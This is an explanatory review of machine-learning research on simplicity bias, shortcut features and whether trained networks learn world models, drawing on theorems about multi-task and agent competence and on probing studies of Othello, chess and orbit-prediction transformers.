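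The environment-specific model is not false, though. The reserve does affect which birds appear in a photograph, so this model includes more of the variables behind the data than the causal model does. It fails in a new reserve because it relies on relationships that hold only in the old ones. A simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from using unreliable features, but also from learning a more complete model of its training data.

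### The colored-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by having networks sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and those of five or more. The digit's shape was the causal feature. The digits were also green or red, and the images came from two environments. In one, green went with the low digits and red with the high ones, and in the other the colors were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own set of watermark patterns, so a network that memorized them could identify which environment an image came from and therefore whether its color indicated a low or high digit.

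The researchers tested the two switches in separate experiments. In the first, three-quarters of the images came from one environment, so color alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always did. There were no useful watermarks. In the second, the environments were equally common, which made color useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape gave the right answer at most 85% of the time. Color and watermark together always gave the right answer, but using them meant memorizing 100 patterns.

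The experimenters estimated *L* from how quickly a network learned each feature. For each feature, they shuffled the others, trained networks on larger and larger sets of examples, and measured how well each network predicted the next batch. *L* is the total number of excess bits these predictions required before the network reached its final accuracy. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples therefore counts as simple.

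Trained networks switched features at close to the predicted dataset sizes. Across settings with varying noise and numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped relying on color at smaller dataset sizes when it was less reliable, and kept relying on shape up to larger sizes when there were more watermarks to memorize. The real switches were gradual, because a network can partly use two features at once.

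This is strong evidence that networks trade simplicity against accuracy in roughly this way. But the measure of simplicity came from the networks' own learning speed, so the correlation does not show that they favor features with short descriptions in a language independent of the networks. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real data are often harder to separate.

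The same accounting could explain why the networks in the earlier experiment kept using a feature that was right only 95% of the time. That feature was uninformative for one example in ten, so relying on it wasted about 0.1 bits per label. A network that is still guessing between two classes wastes about one bit per label. If a network needed 10,000 examples to learn a better feature, *L* could be as high as about 10,000 bits, and the network would then switch to that feature only at around 100,000 examples. Networks may therefore keep using a simpler feature even when the dataset is large enough for them to learn the better one on its own.

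### Tasks that need more complex functions

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases besides shortcuts in which a simplicity bias does harm. They changed the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each layer of a network applies. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Earlier work had found that ReLU is responsible for much of the simplicity bias in common designs.

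Teney and colleagues searched for a better activation function for each dataset. They represented the function as a line through about 50 adjustable points, trained a fresh network with it, then moved the points to improve its accuracy on examples held back from training. After many rounds, the result can be a smooth curve, a wave or something jagged. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rises and falls along straight paths between training examples.

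| Task | With ReLU | With a learned activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (four datasets) | Close to the best found | Almost the same |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Much less accurate than classification | Clearly better |
| Classifying rows of tables (16 datasets) | Usually worse than decision trees | About as good as trees, sometimes better |
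| Classifying digit-and-photograph collages | Uses only the digit | Can shift toward either half |
| Arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks | Often learns the rule late or never | Learns faster or more accurately |

On images, a search that started from ReLU ended at a slightly smoothed version that many networks already use. On the tasks where ReLU did worse, the better networks generally computed more complex functions. This can help with tabular data because a small change in the input, such as moving from one day of the week to the next, may change the outcome abruptly, whereas similar photographs usually have the same label. Among the tabular datasets, simple functions did best on one about credit-card defaults, and more complex functions did best on several others.

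These results are consistent with the finding by Goldblum's group that image networks predict well on tabular data, because a network can do well on such data and still lose to a method whose bias suits it better. Teney and colleagues themselves accept that the simplicity bias works very well on average.

Like the parity function, the arithmetic tasks are easy to program but hard for a network with the usual bias. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 27, so the answer drops from 26 to 0 whenever the sum reaches a multiple of 27. For such sums, the search found activation functions that resembled sine waves, and networks with them learned this task about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A bias toward repeating patterns suited the task much better than the ReLU networks' bias toward a different kind of simplicity.

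In the collage experiment, the learned activation function made the network rely less on the digit, but it did not solve the problem of shortcuts. To find that function, the experimenters needed examples in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know in advance which feature they wanted the network to use. With enough further training, the network came to rely mainly on the digit anyway. The experiments also used fairly simple networks, and complexity did not explain every improvement. On photographs of house numbers, networks with learned activation functions and networks with ReLU differed in accuracy even when they computed equally complex functions.

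### Why photographs suit neural networks

If the usual bias suits photographs, something about photographs should explain it. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for the explanation in the statistics of natural images. They draw on work from the 1990s by Ruderman and Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured how much of the variation in brightness came from coarse patterns and how much from fine detail. For patterns that repeat *k* times per unit of distance, the amount of variation was

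*S*(*k*) = *A* / *k*^(2 − η)

with η equal to about 0.19 and *A* a constant that depends on the overall contrast. A law of this form means that the statistics look the same after zooming in or out. They were also very robust. When Ruderman turned every pixel either fully black or fully white, η changed only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern by imagining someone who drops cardboard shapes on the ground at random, each painted a single shade of gray. Later shapes partly cover earlier ones. Nearby pixels probably belong to the same shape and have the same brightness, while distant pixels probably belong to different shapes. If the shapes have a suitable range of sizes, the picture has the same statistics as the photographs. So these statistics reflect the fact that the world contains separate objects of many apparent sizes that hide one another.

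Batterman and Woodward conjecture that networks succeed on photographs because training favors smooth functions, and brightness varies smoothly within objects. But brightness changing smoothly from one pixel to the next does not imply that a classifier's output changes smoothly from one photograph to another. Their observation that few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog is more directly relevant, because it means most images are far from the boundary between classes.

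Batterman and Woodward's broader argument does not depend on the conjecture. In the random-label experiment, the labels changed while the bias stayed the same, so the bias alone cannot explain why networks succeed on real labels. They conclude that no single ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex is right for every kind of data, and they cite networks' weaker performance on tabular data as support.

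A good match between bias and data would still not guarantee a world model. Comparing pixels in pairs can help show whether they belong to the same object, but not whether that object is a cat or a dog. Batterman and Woodward think networks must use relationships among three or more pixels to make that distinction. In their tests, such relationships distinguished handwritten sevens from fours much better than pairs did. They acknowledge that these relationships may be too complicated to correspond to any variables people would recognize. In that case, a network could use patterns that objects cause without representing the objects.

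### Norton's view of simplicity

John Norton (2021) extends this kind of argument to all appeals to simplicity. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that the word "simplicity" is convenient shorthand for facts about a subject.

Suppose we find a line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach. We conclude that one bird walked past, not that two one-legged birds hopped along in coordination, and we might say that one bird is the simpler explanation. Farther along, hundreds of tracks cross the sand. One bird could have made them all, and that explanation involves fewer birds, but we conclude that a flock landed there. We draw both conclusions because we know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

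The same preference can mislead without the right facts. Isaac Newton held that we should give similar effects the same cause as far as possible, and one of his examples was the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. But the sun shines by nuclear fusion, not by burning fuel. Norton suggests that Newton was really relying on the belief that only burning could produce such intense light.

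How simple a description is also depends on the facts, because they determine which language is suitable. When general relativity became famous in 1919, it was notorious for its difficulty. By the 1970s, physicists were writing the theory in a language that suited it, and a standard textbook described it as having the simplest geometric foundation of any physical theory. Norton argues that once people have a language in which the truths about a subject are short, looking for short statements will lead them to the truth, but that the real achievement is finding the language.

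Something similar may be true of a network's design, which corresponds to the choice of language. Teney and colleagues think researchers settled on ReLU by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, a ReLU network's simplicity bias already contains some of what people have learned about images, and its success on image tasks is poor evidence that simple functions are true in general.

On Norton's view, whether the simplest feature is the true one depends on the dataset. We know that water is a shortcut in the bird photographs because we know that a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. A network trained only on the labels lacks this information unless its design or data supply it. But Chen's objection to Sober also applies here, since people may need a general preference for simplicity to learn such facts.

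### Whether varied pretraining removes shortcuts

Developers first train many modern networks on a large and varied collection of data, a step called pretraining, and may then adapt them to a particular task. Defenders of the simplicity bias can reply that pretraining removes many shortcuts. For example, the rule that ducks come with water is little help to a network trained on images of ducks on lawns, in kitchens and in cartoons.

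Variety makes the shortcut less accurate, which raises its *D* in the formula. The colored-digit experiments support this part of the reply. When Marty and colleagues weakened the link between color and label, networks switched to shape with fewer examples. In the invented bird example, raising the shortcut's waste from 0.5 to 0.9 bits per label would move the first switch from 2,500 examples to 1,250.

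Pretraining can also lower *L* for the causal model, because a network that can already recognize birds needs few additional bits to label them. If the causal model needed 300 bits instead of 1,100, and nothing else changed, the first switch would come at only 500 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest this is why pretraining helps, and cite work from 2019 that found pretraining can make networks more robust. But in their own experiments, they trained every network from scratch.

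A network can still rely on a shortcut after varied pretraining and further training. BERT had learned from a large collection of books and encyclopedia articles before McCoy's group trained 100 copies of it further, yet even the best copy often failed when the subject and object traded places. BERT is tiny by current standards, so this result does not show how often today's models make such mistakes.

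Pretraining may also reduce the bits needed for environment-specific features. For example, a network that has already learned to recognize many landscapes needs fewer bits to work out where a photograph was taken. If pretraining reduced the causal model to 300 bits and the environment-specific model to 1,500, the second switch would come at 24,000 examples instead of 80,000. The earlier switch would do little harm if the network were used only on familiar places, and more varied training would leave fewer places unfamiliar. Training on many tasks at once might help further, because a shortcut usually helps with only a few tasks, while the variables behind the data can matter to all of them.

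## When the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen formalized the idea that training on many tasks favors the variables behind the data. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the tasks, the simplest way to solve all of them uses the true variables. This matters because data alone cannot identify those variables.

### Why data alone are not enough

A stairwell has one lamp and two switches, *a* and *b*. People leave each switch up or down at random, and the lamp is on whenever the switches are in the same position. If we write 1 for "up" and "on" and −1 for "down" and "off", the lamp's state is the product *ab*.

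Suppose someone has thousands of records of the stairwell in an unfamiliar code, and assumes that two independent variables, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, generated them. The two switches fit this description. The first switch and the lamp also fit, because the lamp is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down. The second switch can then be calculated from these two, since *a* × *ab* = *b*. Both pairs explain the records equally well, and more records would not help to choose between them.

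Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that continuous variables have the same problem. Zhang, Chen and Chen use a version of this result from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), by Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues. Any set of hidden variables can be stretched and bent until they are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Points with this distribution form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the cloud and then reversing the stretching and bending gives new variables with exactly the same distribution as the originals, although each may be a complicated mixture of the old ones. With a matching change to the function that produces the data, the new variables generate exactly the same data.

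This seems to mean that we can't count on a network to learn a world model, because fit alone does not favor the true variables over the mixtures. The usual remedy is to add assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* explains that we must either restrict how the variables produce the data, for instance to linear functions, or add constraints on the variables themselves. Zhang, Chen and Chen object that methods which constrain the variables are often more complicated than the ordinary training of language models, and harder to scale up. Such methods would not explain how an ordinary network could learn a world model, but the network's own simplicity bias might.

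### The degree of a function

Computers store every number as bits, so Zhang, Chen and Chen treat all variables as lists of 1s and −1s. There is exactly one way to write any function of such variables as a sum of products, each with its own coefficient. For example, the larger of *x* and *y* is

½ + ½*x* + ½*y* − ½*xy*

The degree of a function is the number of variables in its largest product, which is 2 here. If a function has several outputs, we add their degrees. Earlier work found that several kinds of network favor functions of low degree. The parity function is very complex by this measure, as it is by sensitivity, because with seven inputs it has the highest possible degree, 7.

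A network may also compute its answer in stages, first extracting variables from the data and then using them. Its realization degree is the sum of the degrees of the stages. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in realization degree. A bias toward a low realization degree is thus a bias toward simple *ways of computing* a function, which is the kind of bias that a world model needs. But Zhang, Chen and Chen assume that a network minimizes the realization degree and do not derive this from how training works.

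### From one task to many

For a single task, computing the answer directly from the data never has a higher realization degree than extracting the hidden variables first. Extracting variables that the task does not need only adds to the degree. For example, someone who only wants to know whether the lamp is on can look at the lamp and ignore the switches.

With many tasks, a network can extract the hidden variables once and reuse them for every task. It can extract *d* variables with a total degree of at most *d*², so the shared representation has the lower realization degree once it saves more than *d*² in degree across all the tasks. If there are ten hidden variables and the average saving is 2 per task, more than 50 tasks are enough.

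Zhang, Chen and Chen point out that common training methods, such as predicting the next piece of a text, amount to solving many tasks at once. The choice of tasks also matters. Training a network to reproduce its own input is a poor way to produce a representation, because the network can copy the input. Filling in missing parts of an image is probably better, because the missing parts are much easier to predict from a representation of what the image shows.

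None of this determines *which* shared representation is simplest. Suppose the tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions of the hidden variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that, as the number of tasks grows, the average complexity of solving them becomes the same for every representation with enough information to do so. Each representation makes some functions simple and others complex, and these effects cancel out over the full set of functions. Zhang, Chen and Chen compare this result with the no-free-lunch theorem.

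The main theorem assumes that tasks are drawn in a way that favors functions that are simple in the true variables. We first pick a number *k* from 1 to *d* at random, with every value having a nonzero probability, and then pick uniformly among the functions of the true variables with degree at most *k*. As the number of tasks grows, the representation with the lowest average complexity recovers the true variables exactly, except possibly for their order and signs.

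The stairwell example is a simplified version of this result. It has only three possible tasks, reporting the first switch, the second switch or the lamp, and it ignores the complexity of extracting the variables. One network represents both switches, and the other represents the first switch and the lamp.

| Task | Degree, both switches | Degree, first switch and lamp |
|---|---|---|
| First switch | 1 | 1 |
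| Second switch | 1 | 2 |
| Lamp | 2 | 1 |
| Total, equal weights | 4 | 4 |
| Average, weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | **1.2** | 1.4 |
| Average, weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 | 1.5 | **1.2** |

The two representations tie when the weights are equal. The representation with the true variables wins if tasks about the switches are more common than tasks about the lamp, as in the row with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

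The general proof is similar. A change of variables either maps the set of low-degree functions onto itself or turns some of them into higher-degree functions, so it can raise the set's total degree but never lower it. For functions of degree 1, only reordering the variables and flipping their signs leaves the total unchanged.

### Gaps in the theorems

The proof relies on tasks of degree 1, in which the answer is a single hidden variable or its opposite. Zhang, Chen and Chen acknowledge this as a limitation. In their example, the hidden variables are *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃, and the rival set is *z*₁, *z*₁*z*₂ and *z*₁*z*₃. Without tasks of degree 1, the two sets tie. For instance, *z*₂ is the product of the rival set's first two members, and a product of two variables is no more complex than the other tasks.

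They believe such ties are rare when there are more variables, because adding a fourth variable breaks this example. But that depends on the tasks being varied. If every task were a function of degree at most 2, the rival set *z*₁, *z*₁*z*₂, *z*₁*z*₃ and so on would tie for any number of variables, because the product of any two of its members contains at most two of the true variables.

Another theorem concerns cases left out of training. During training, at most *r* hidden variables are −1 at once, and the task is to compute the product of more than *r* of them. Zhang, Chen and Chen conclude that a network with the true variables will make no errors on the remaining cases. Their proof seems to fail because it requires a rule of degree *r* or less to equal a product of more than *r* variables everywhere. No such rule exists, since each function can be written in only one way as a weighted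 sum of products of distinct variables.

Suppose that in the stairwell, at most one switch was ever down during training. Then the formula *a* + *b* − 1 always gave the right state of the lamp, and it has a lower degree than *ab*. When both switches are down, the lamp is on, but the formula gives −3. A network could therefore have the right variables and a bias toward low degree, and still learn the wrong rule for combining them.

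### Architecture and the physics experiments

The result can also fail because of the network's design. Designs differ in which functions they can compute simply, and Zhang, Chen and Chen call a design compatible if it preserves the degree of every product of variables. The main theorem still holds for compatible designs, but for some incompatible ones the simplest representation mixes the true variables. For example, suppose that copying the first of a network's two variables has a complexity of 1, as does multiplying the two, but copying the second has a complexity of 2. With the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average complexity is 1.4 if the network represents both switches and 1.2 if it represents the first switch and the lamp.

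Zhang, Chen and Chen tested whether a more suitable design helps in practice. A network with ReLU units can fit a curve such as *x*³ very closely within the range of its training data, but its simplest fit is a chain of straight pieces, which departs from the curve outside that range. The researchers replaced a quarter of the ReLU units with units that pass their input on unchanged, and another quarter with units that square it. They trained networks on polynomials between −1 and 1 and tested them between −2 and 2. The modified networks extrapolated much better on quadratic and cubic curves.

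The physics experiments simulated a ball falling in an arc and two balls colliding without losing energy. A transformer received the first three of 32 frames and had to predict the rest. It trained on a million sequences and was tested on sequences with larger and faster balls. In the falling task, the training balls started at speeds of 1 to 4 and the test balls at 4.5 to 6. A standard transformer and one with the modified units both fit the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one made smaller errors on the test sequences in both tasks. In one collision that Zhang, Chen and Chen illustrate, both were accurate until the balls met, and the modified transformer was more accurate afterwards.

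These experiments are evidence that a suitable design helps networks extrapolate, but they are weak evidence about hidden variables, because the input already listed each ball's radius and position and the experimenters did not examine what the networks represented. The squaring units also suited the falling ball, whose height depends on the square of the time. Zhang, Chen and Chen reply that nobody has to know the right form in advance, because a network with several kinds of unit can learn to use the ones that suit the task. They describe the experiments as small demonstrations.

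### Simple in which variables?

In a plain-language summary, Zhang, Chen and Chen write that a network must prefer simple solutions and train on enough tasks to "understand the data". Their theorem also requires that the tasks tend to be simple in the true variables, and the result depends mostly on this condition.

The last row of the stairwell table shows why. If half the tasks are about the lamp, the first switch and the lamp become the simplest pair. In this example, the average complexity of a pair is always 1 plus the weight of the quantity it leaves out, so the simplest solution leaves out whichever quantity the tasks involve least, even if that quantity is one of the switches that control the lamp. A real dataset could easily contain more questions about the lamp than about the switches, because people mostly care whether the stairs are lit.

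This is another form of language relativity, in which each set of variables is a language for describing the tasks. Zhang, Chen and Chen measure task complexity in the language of the true variables, which gives that language its advantage. They support this choice by citing evidence that real data are highly compressible. But the evidence from Goldblum's group shows only that labels have short descriptions given the images, not that those descriptions are shortest in terms of the variables that produced the images.

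The theorem also leaves out how hard the true variables are to extract, because it spreads that difficulty over an unlimited number of tasks. When the number of tasks is limited, the difficulty can matter. Suppose a camera shows the first switch and the lamp but not the second switch. Extracting both switches then has a degree of 3, and extracting the first switch and the lamp has a degree of 2. With the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, using the switches reduces the degree by 0.2 per task, so it gives a lower total only after more than five tasks. If the weights were so nearly equal that the reduction was only 0.01 per task, it would take more than a hundred tasks.

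The assumption is still reasonable in some domains. Many physical effects depend directly on only a few quantities, so predictions about them are often simple in terms of those quantities. A wide range of tasks would also make the wrong variables less likely to fit by chance. For example, the lamp's state is a convenient variable while the bulb works, but it is a poor guide to the switches once the bulb burns out. Tasks that include such changes favor the true variables regardless of how often people ask about those variables.

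### World models from competence

Some theorems derive world models from this kind of reliability without assuming a simplicity bias. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables cause others. The agent must keep deciding well after local interventions, which are changes to a variable that do not depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value, flipping it or adding noise. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot practice under the new conditions.

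Interventions can distinguish variables that can't be told apart from the original records. Removing the bulb turns off the lamp but doesn't move the switches, whereas moving one switch turns the lamp on or off. An agent that correctly decides whether to carry a flashlight after every such change must have information about which variables control which.

Richens and Everitt prove that we can recover this information from the agent's decisions. Suppose that carrying the flashlight is worthwhile only if the chance of darkness is above 60%. We tell the agent that someone has removed the bulb with a probability of *q*, and we raise *q* until the agent starts to carry the flashlight. If this happens at *q* = 20%, the chance *p* that the stairs are dark when the bulb is in place must satisfy

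0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.6

so *p* is 50%. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions reveals the other probabilities and which variables cause which. For almost all decision problems of this kind, perfect decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than perfect, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to decide well after such changes.

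The theorem does not imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data do not identify the causal structure, no learner can be sure of deciding well after every intervention. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, and it requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less.

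In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that can reach many different goals in one environment. The environment has a limited number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a certain probability. They define a world model as a good estimate of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.

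Their method is to give the agent choices and watch its first move. Imagine a lever that opens a door 30% of the time. The agent will pull it 100 times, and must first commit either to at most *k* openings or to more than *k*. A perfect agent commits to "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 29 and to "at most *k*" from 30 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals the probability. In general, if an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine each probability *P* to within

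√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability is 50% and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent, goals of 51 steps guarantee an estimate within about 11 percentage points. Getting within about one point takes goals of roughly 5,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

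This is a strong result about the information in an agent's behavior, but the theorem applies to any agent that meets the conditions, however it works inside. It would therefore also apply to an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and situation. Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, such a table would not contain a world model in the full sense. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show how an agent uses the information, for example whether it plans with it. They also assume the agent observes the environment's complete state, and leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

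Several later papers address that gap. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe the full state. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent may reach such a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, Cifuentes concedes, the agent "does not need to know the underlying world to be optimal".

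In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav study agents that see only part of their environment but can start over repeatedly. Goyal and Yadav recover a model that predicts the agent's observations, but not a model of the hidden variables behind them. Someone who only saw the lamp could have a perfect model of this kind without knowing that there were two switches.

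*World Models in Pieces* (2026) challenges the assumption that an agent could be competent at every goal, arguing that this is impossible in a world much larger than the agent and that real competence is local. An agent's behavior may then reveal some parts of its environment well and others poorly, so a model inferred from that behavior can be inaccurate. This fits the original formula, which allows large relative errors for rare events even when the agent is competent at every goal.

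These theorems still require researchers to specify the true variables in advance. Richens and Everitt put them into the definition of an intervention, and Richens and colleagues put them into the goals, much as Zhang, Chen and Chen put them into the distribution of tasks. But starting from competence has an advantage, because researchers can observe competence by changing an environment and watching how well an agent copes. They can check whether a set of tasks is simple in the true variables only if they already know those variables, as they do for board games and simulated orbits. In those cases, they can also look inside the network to see what it has learned.

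## What networks trained on orbits and board games learned

In board games and simulated orbits, researchers know the true variables because people wrote the rules or the simulator. They can train a network until it predicts almost perfectly, then check whether it contains and uses those variables. The results have varied with the data and the network's design.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the color of one disc can require tracking every flip since the start of the game.

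Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, not the rules or the board. It has eight layers and about 25 million weights. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

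The experimenters then trained a probe to read the color of every square from the network's activations. A nonlinear probe did this accurately, but a linear one did poorly. When they altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board instead of finding it in the network.

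Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by describing the board differently. Their linear probe sorted discs into those of the player about to move ("mine") and those of the opponent ("yours"), instead of into black and white as earlier probes had. The probe could read the board in these terms, and shifting the activations along its directions changed the predicted moves. This description suits the task because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

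A probe's score also needs a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how well a classifier could do from a summary of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. It could correctly label 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe for the same labels scored 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network kept track of flips. With "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white, the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which is good evidence that the network did keep track of them.

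Memorized games do not explain these results. Freeborn notes that the network still performs well when experimenters remove large parts of the tree of possible games from its training data. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy from seven other language models that they trained on Othello.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs in a line change color, and in another, trapped discs disappear. The directions a probe found for one game could alter the network's predictions in the other almost as well as the other game's own directions. The networks had therefore learned one representation of the board and used it for both sets of rules, as we would expect if one shared representation is simpler than two.

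*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Researchers who examined the first step in 2024 found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, when someone plays on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward the opponent's color. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but they thought it more likely that the network has only a "bag of heuristics".

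A short program can replay a game of Othello exactly, but it needs up to 60 steps in sequence because each flip can depend on earlier ones. The network has only eight layers, so it cannot run that program. Many local rules that work in parallel may be close to the simplest solution available to a network of this design, so learning them is not clear evidence against a simplicity bias.

### Chess networks that seem not to use the board

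The Othello experiments show both that the network represents the board internally and that changing this representation changes its output. In chess, these two findings do not always occur together. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, then searched for legal games in which a network would reply with an illegal move, and found such games for all 24.

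The failures depended heavily on the opponent. One network, trained on ten million games of random legal moves, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent always played the legal move the network rated most likely. It did so in 67% of games against an opponent that played random legal moves, and in 97% against one that chose moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

Another opponent chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. These moves should have been especially damaging if the network used the board that the probe read, but they produced an illegal reply in 54% of games, fewer than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board a probe finds plays no causal role in predicting the next move. However, they probed only the last layer. A network could have used a board in earlier layers and kept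 only a trace of it at the end, so the result is stronger evidence about those probes than about whether the networks had a board at all.

### Testing a network by retraining it

Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests how a network extrapolates from small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state. It does not read activations, so they did not have to choose where to look inside the network. For each game, they gave every state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labeled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the copies treated sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same state, and the other measures how often the copies treated sequences differently when they lead to different states.

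Both scores are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on Othello and on a much simpler game, in which a piece on a five-position track moves left, moves right or stays put. The networks' top predictions were always legal in the track game and were legal over 99% of the time in Othello. The table also includes a transformer that was not trained on either game before the test.

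| Network | Track, same state | Track, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer did worst on the track, where the whole state is a single number from 1 to 5. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve either of its scores, and the transformer became much worse at distinguishing different boards.

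Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to name a legal move could treat them alike. The transformer's score for telling different boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. All five networks scored lower on boards with the same legal moves, in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

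This grouping is simpler than the true state and is enough to predict the next move, but not later ones, because two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones after the next turn. But a transformer has access to the whole list of earlier moves at every step, so it does not have to carry a complete board forward. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that ordinary next-token training therefore gives transformers no built-in incentive to compress the past into a compact state. They also train the network to predict its own next internal state, and report more compact representations and better planning.

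The low Othello scores do not prove that the networks failed to represent the board. A network that represents the board perfectly might still make similar predictions for two boards that differ by a few discs, which would lower its score for telling states apart. It might also record the order of moves, and fine-tuning on random labels could use that order, which would lower its score for treating identical states alike.

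The transformer's results on more natural tasks also suggest that it had learned much about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to judge whether black or white had more discs. The transformer previously trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on three such tasks, but the correlations ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97. The probe therefore shows that these networks don't rely mainly on the board when they extrapolate from a few arbitrary labels. It is weaker evidence about whether they represent the board at all, and the editing experiments on Othello-GPT suggest that they do.

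### A network trained on orbits

The same researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in a list of planet positions. The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and totaled 20 billion tokens. On new systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would stay where it was.

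In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on simple functions of these quantities and examined how they extrapolated. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

They also tested the network on force directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

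*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and had it predict the force at the others. The predicted forces were poor. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that looks up the two most similar labeled cases. That method did well with the same labels, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that already had the right variables.

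In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five separate samples of the predictions. It found a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. When they ran the search on predictions from the simple method that had the true variables, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

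Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no law, so the five formulas are not five theories inside the network. It is reasonable to conclude that the predictions followed no common law.

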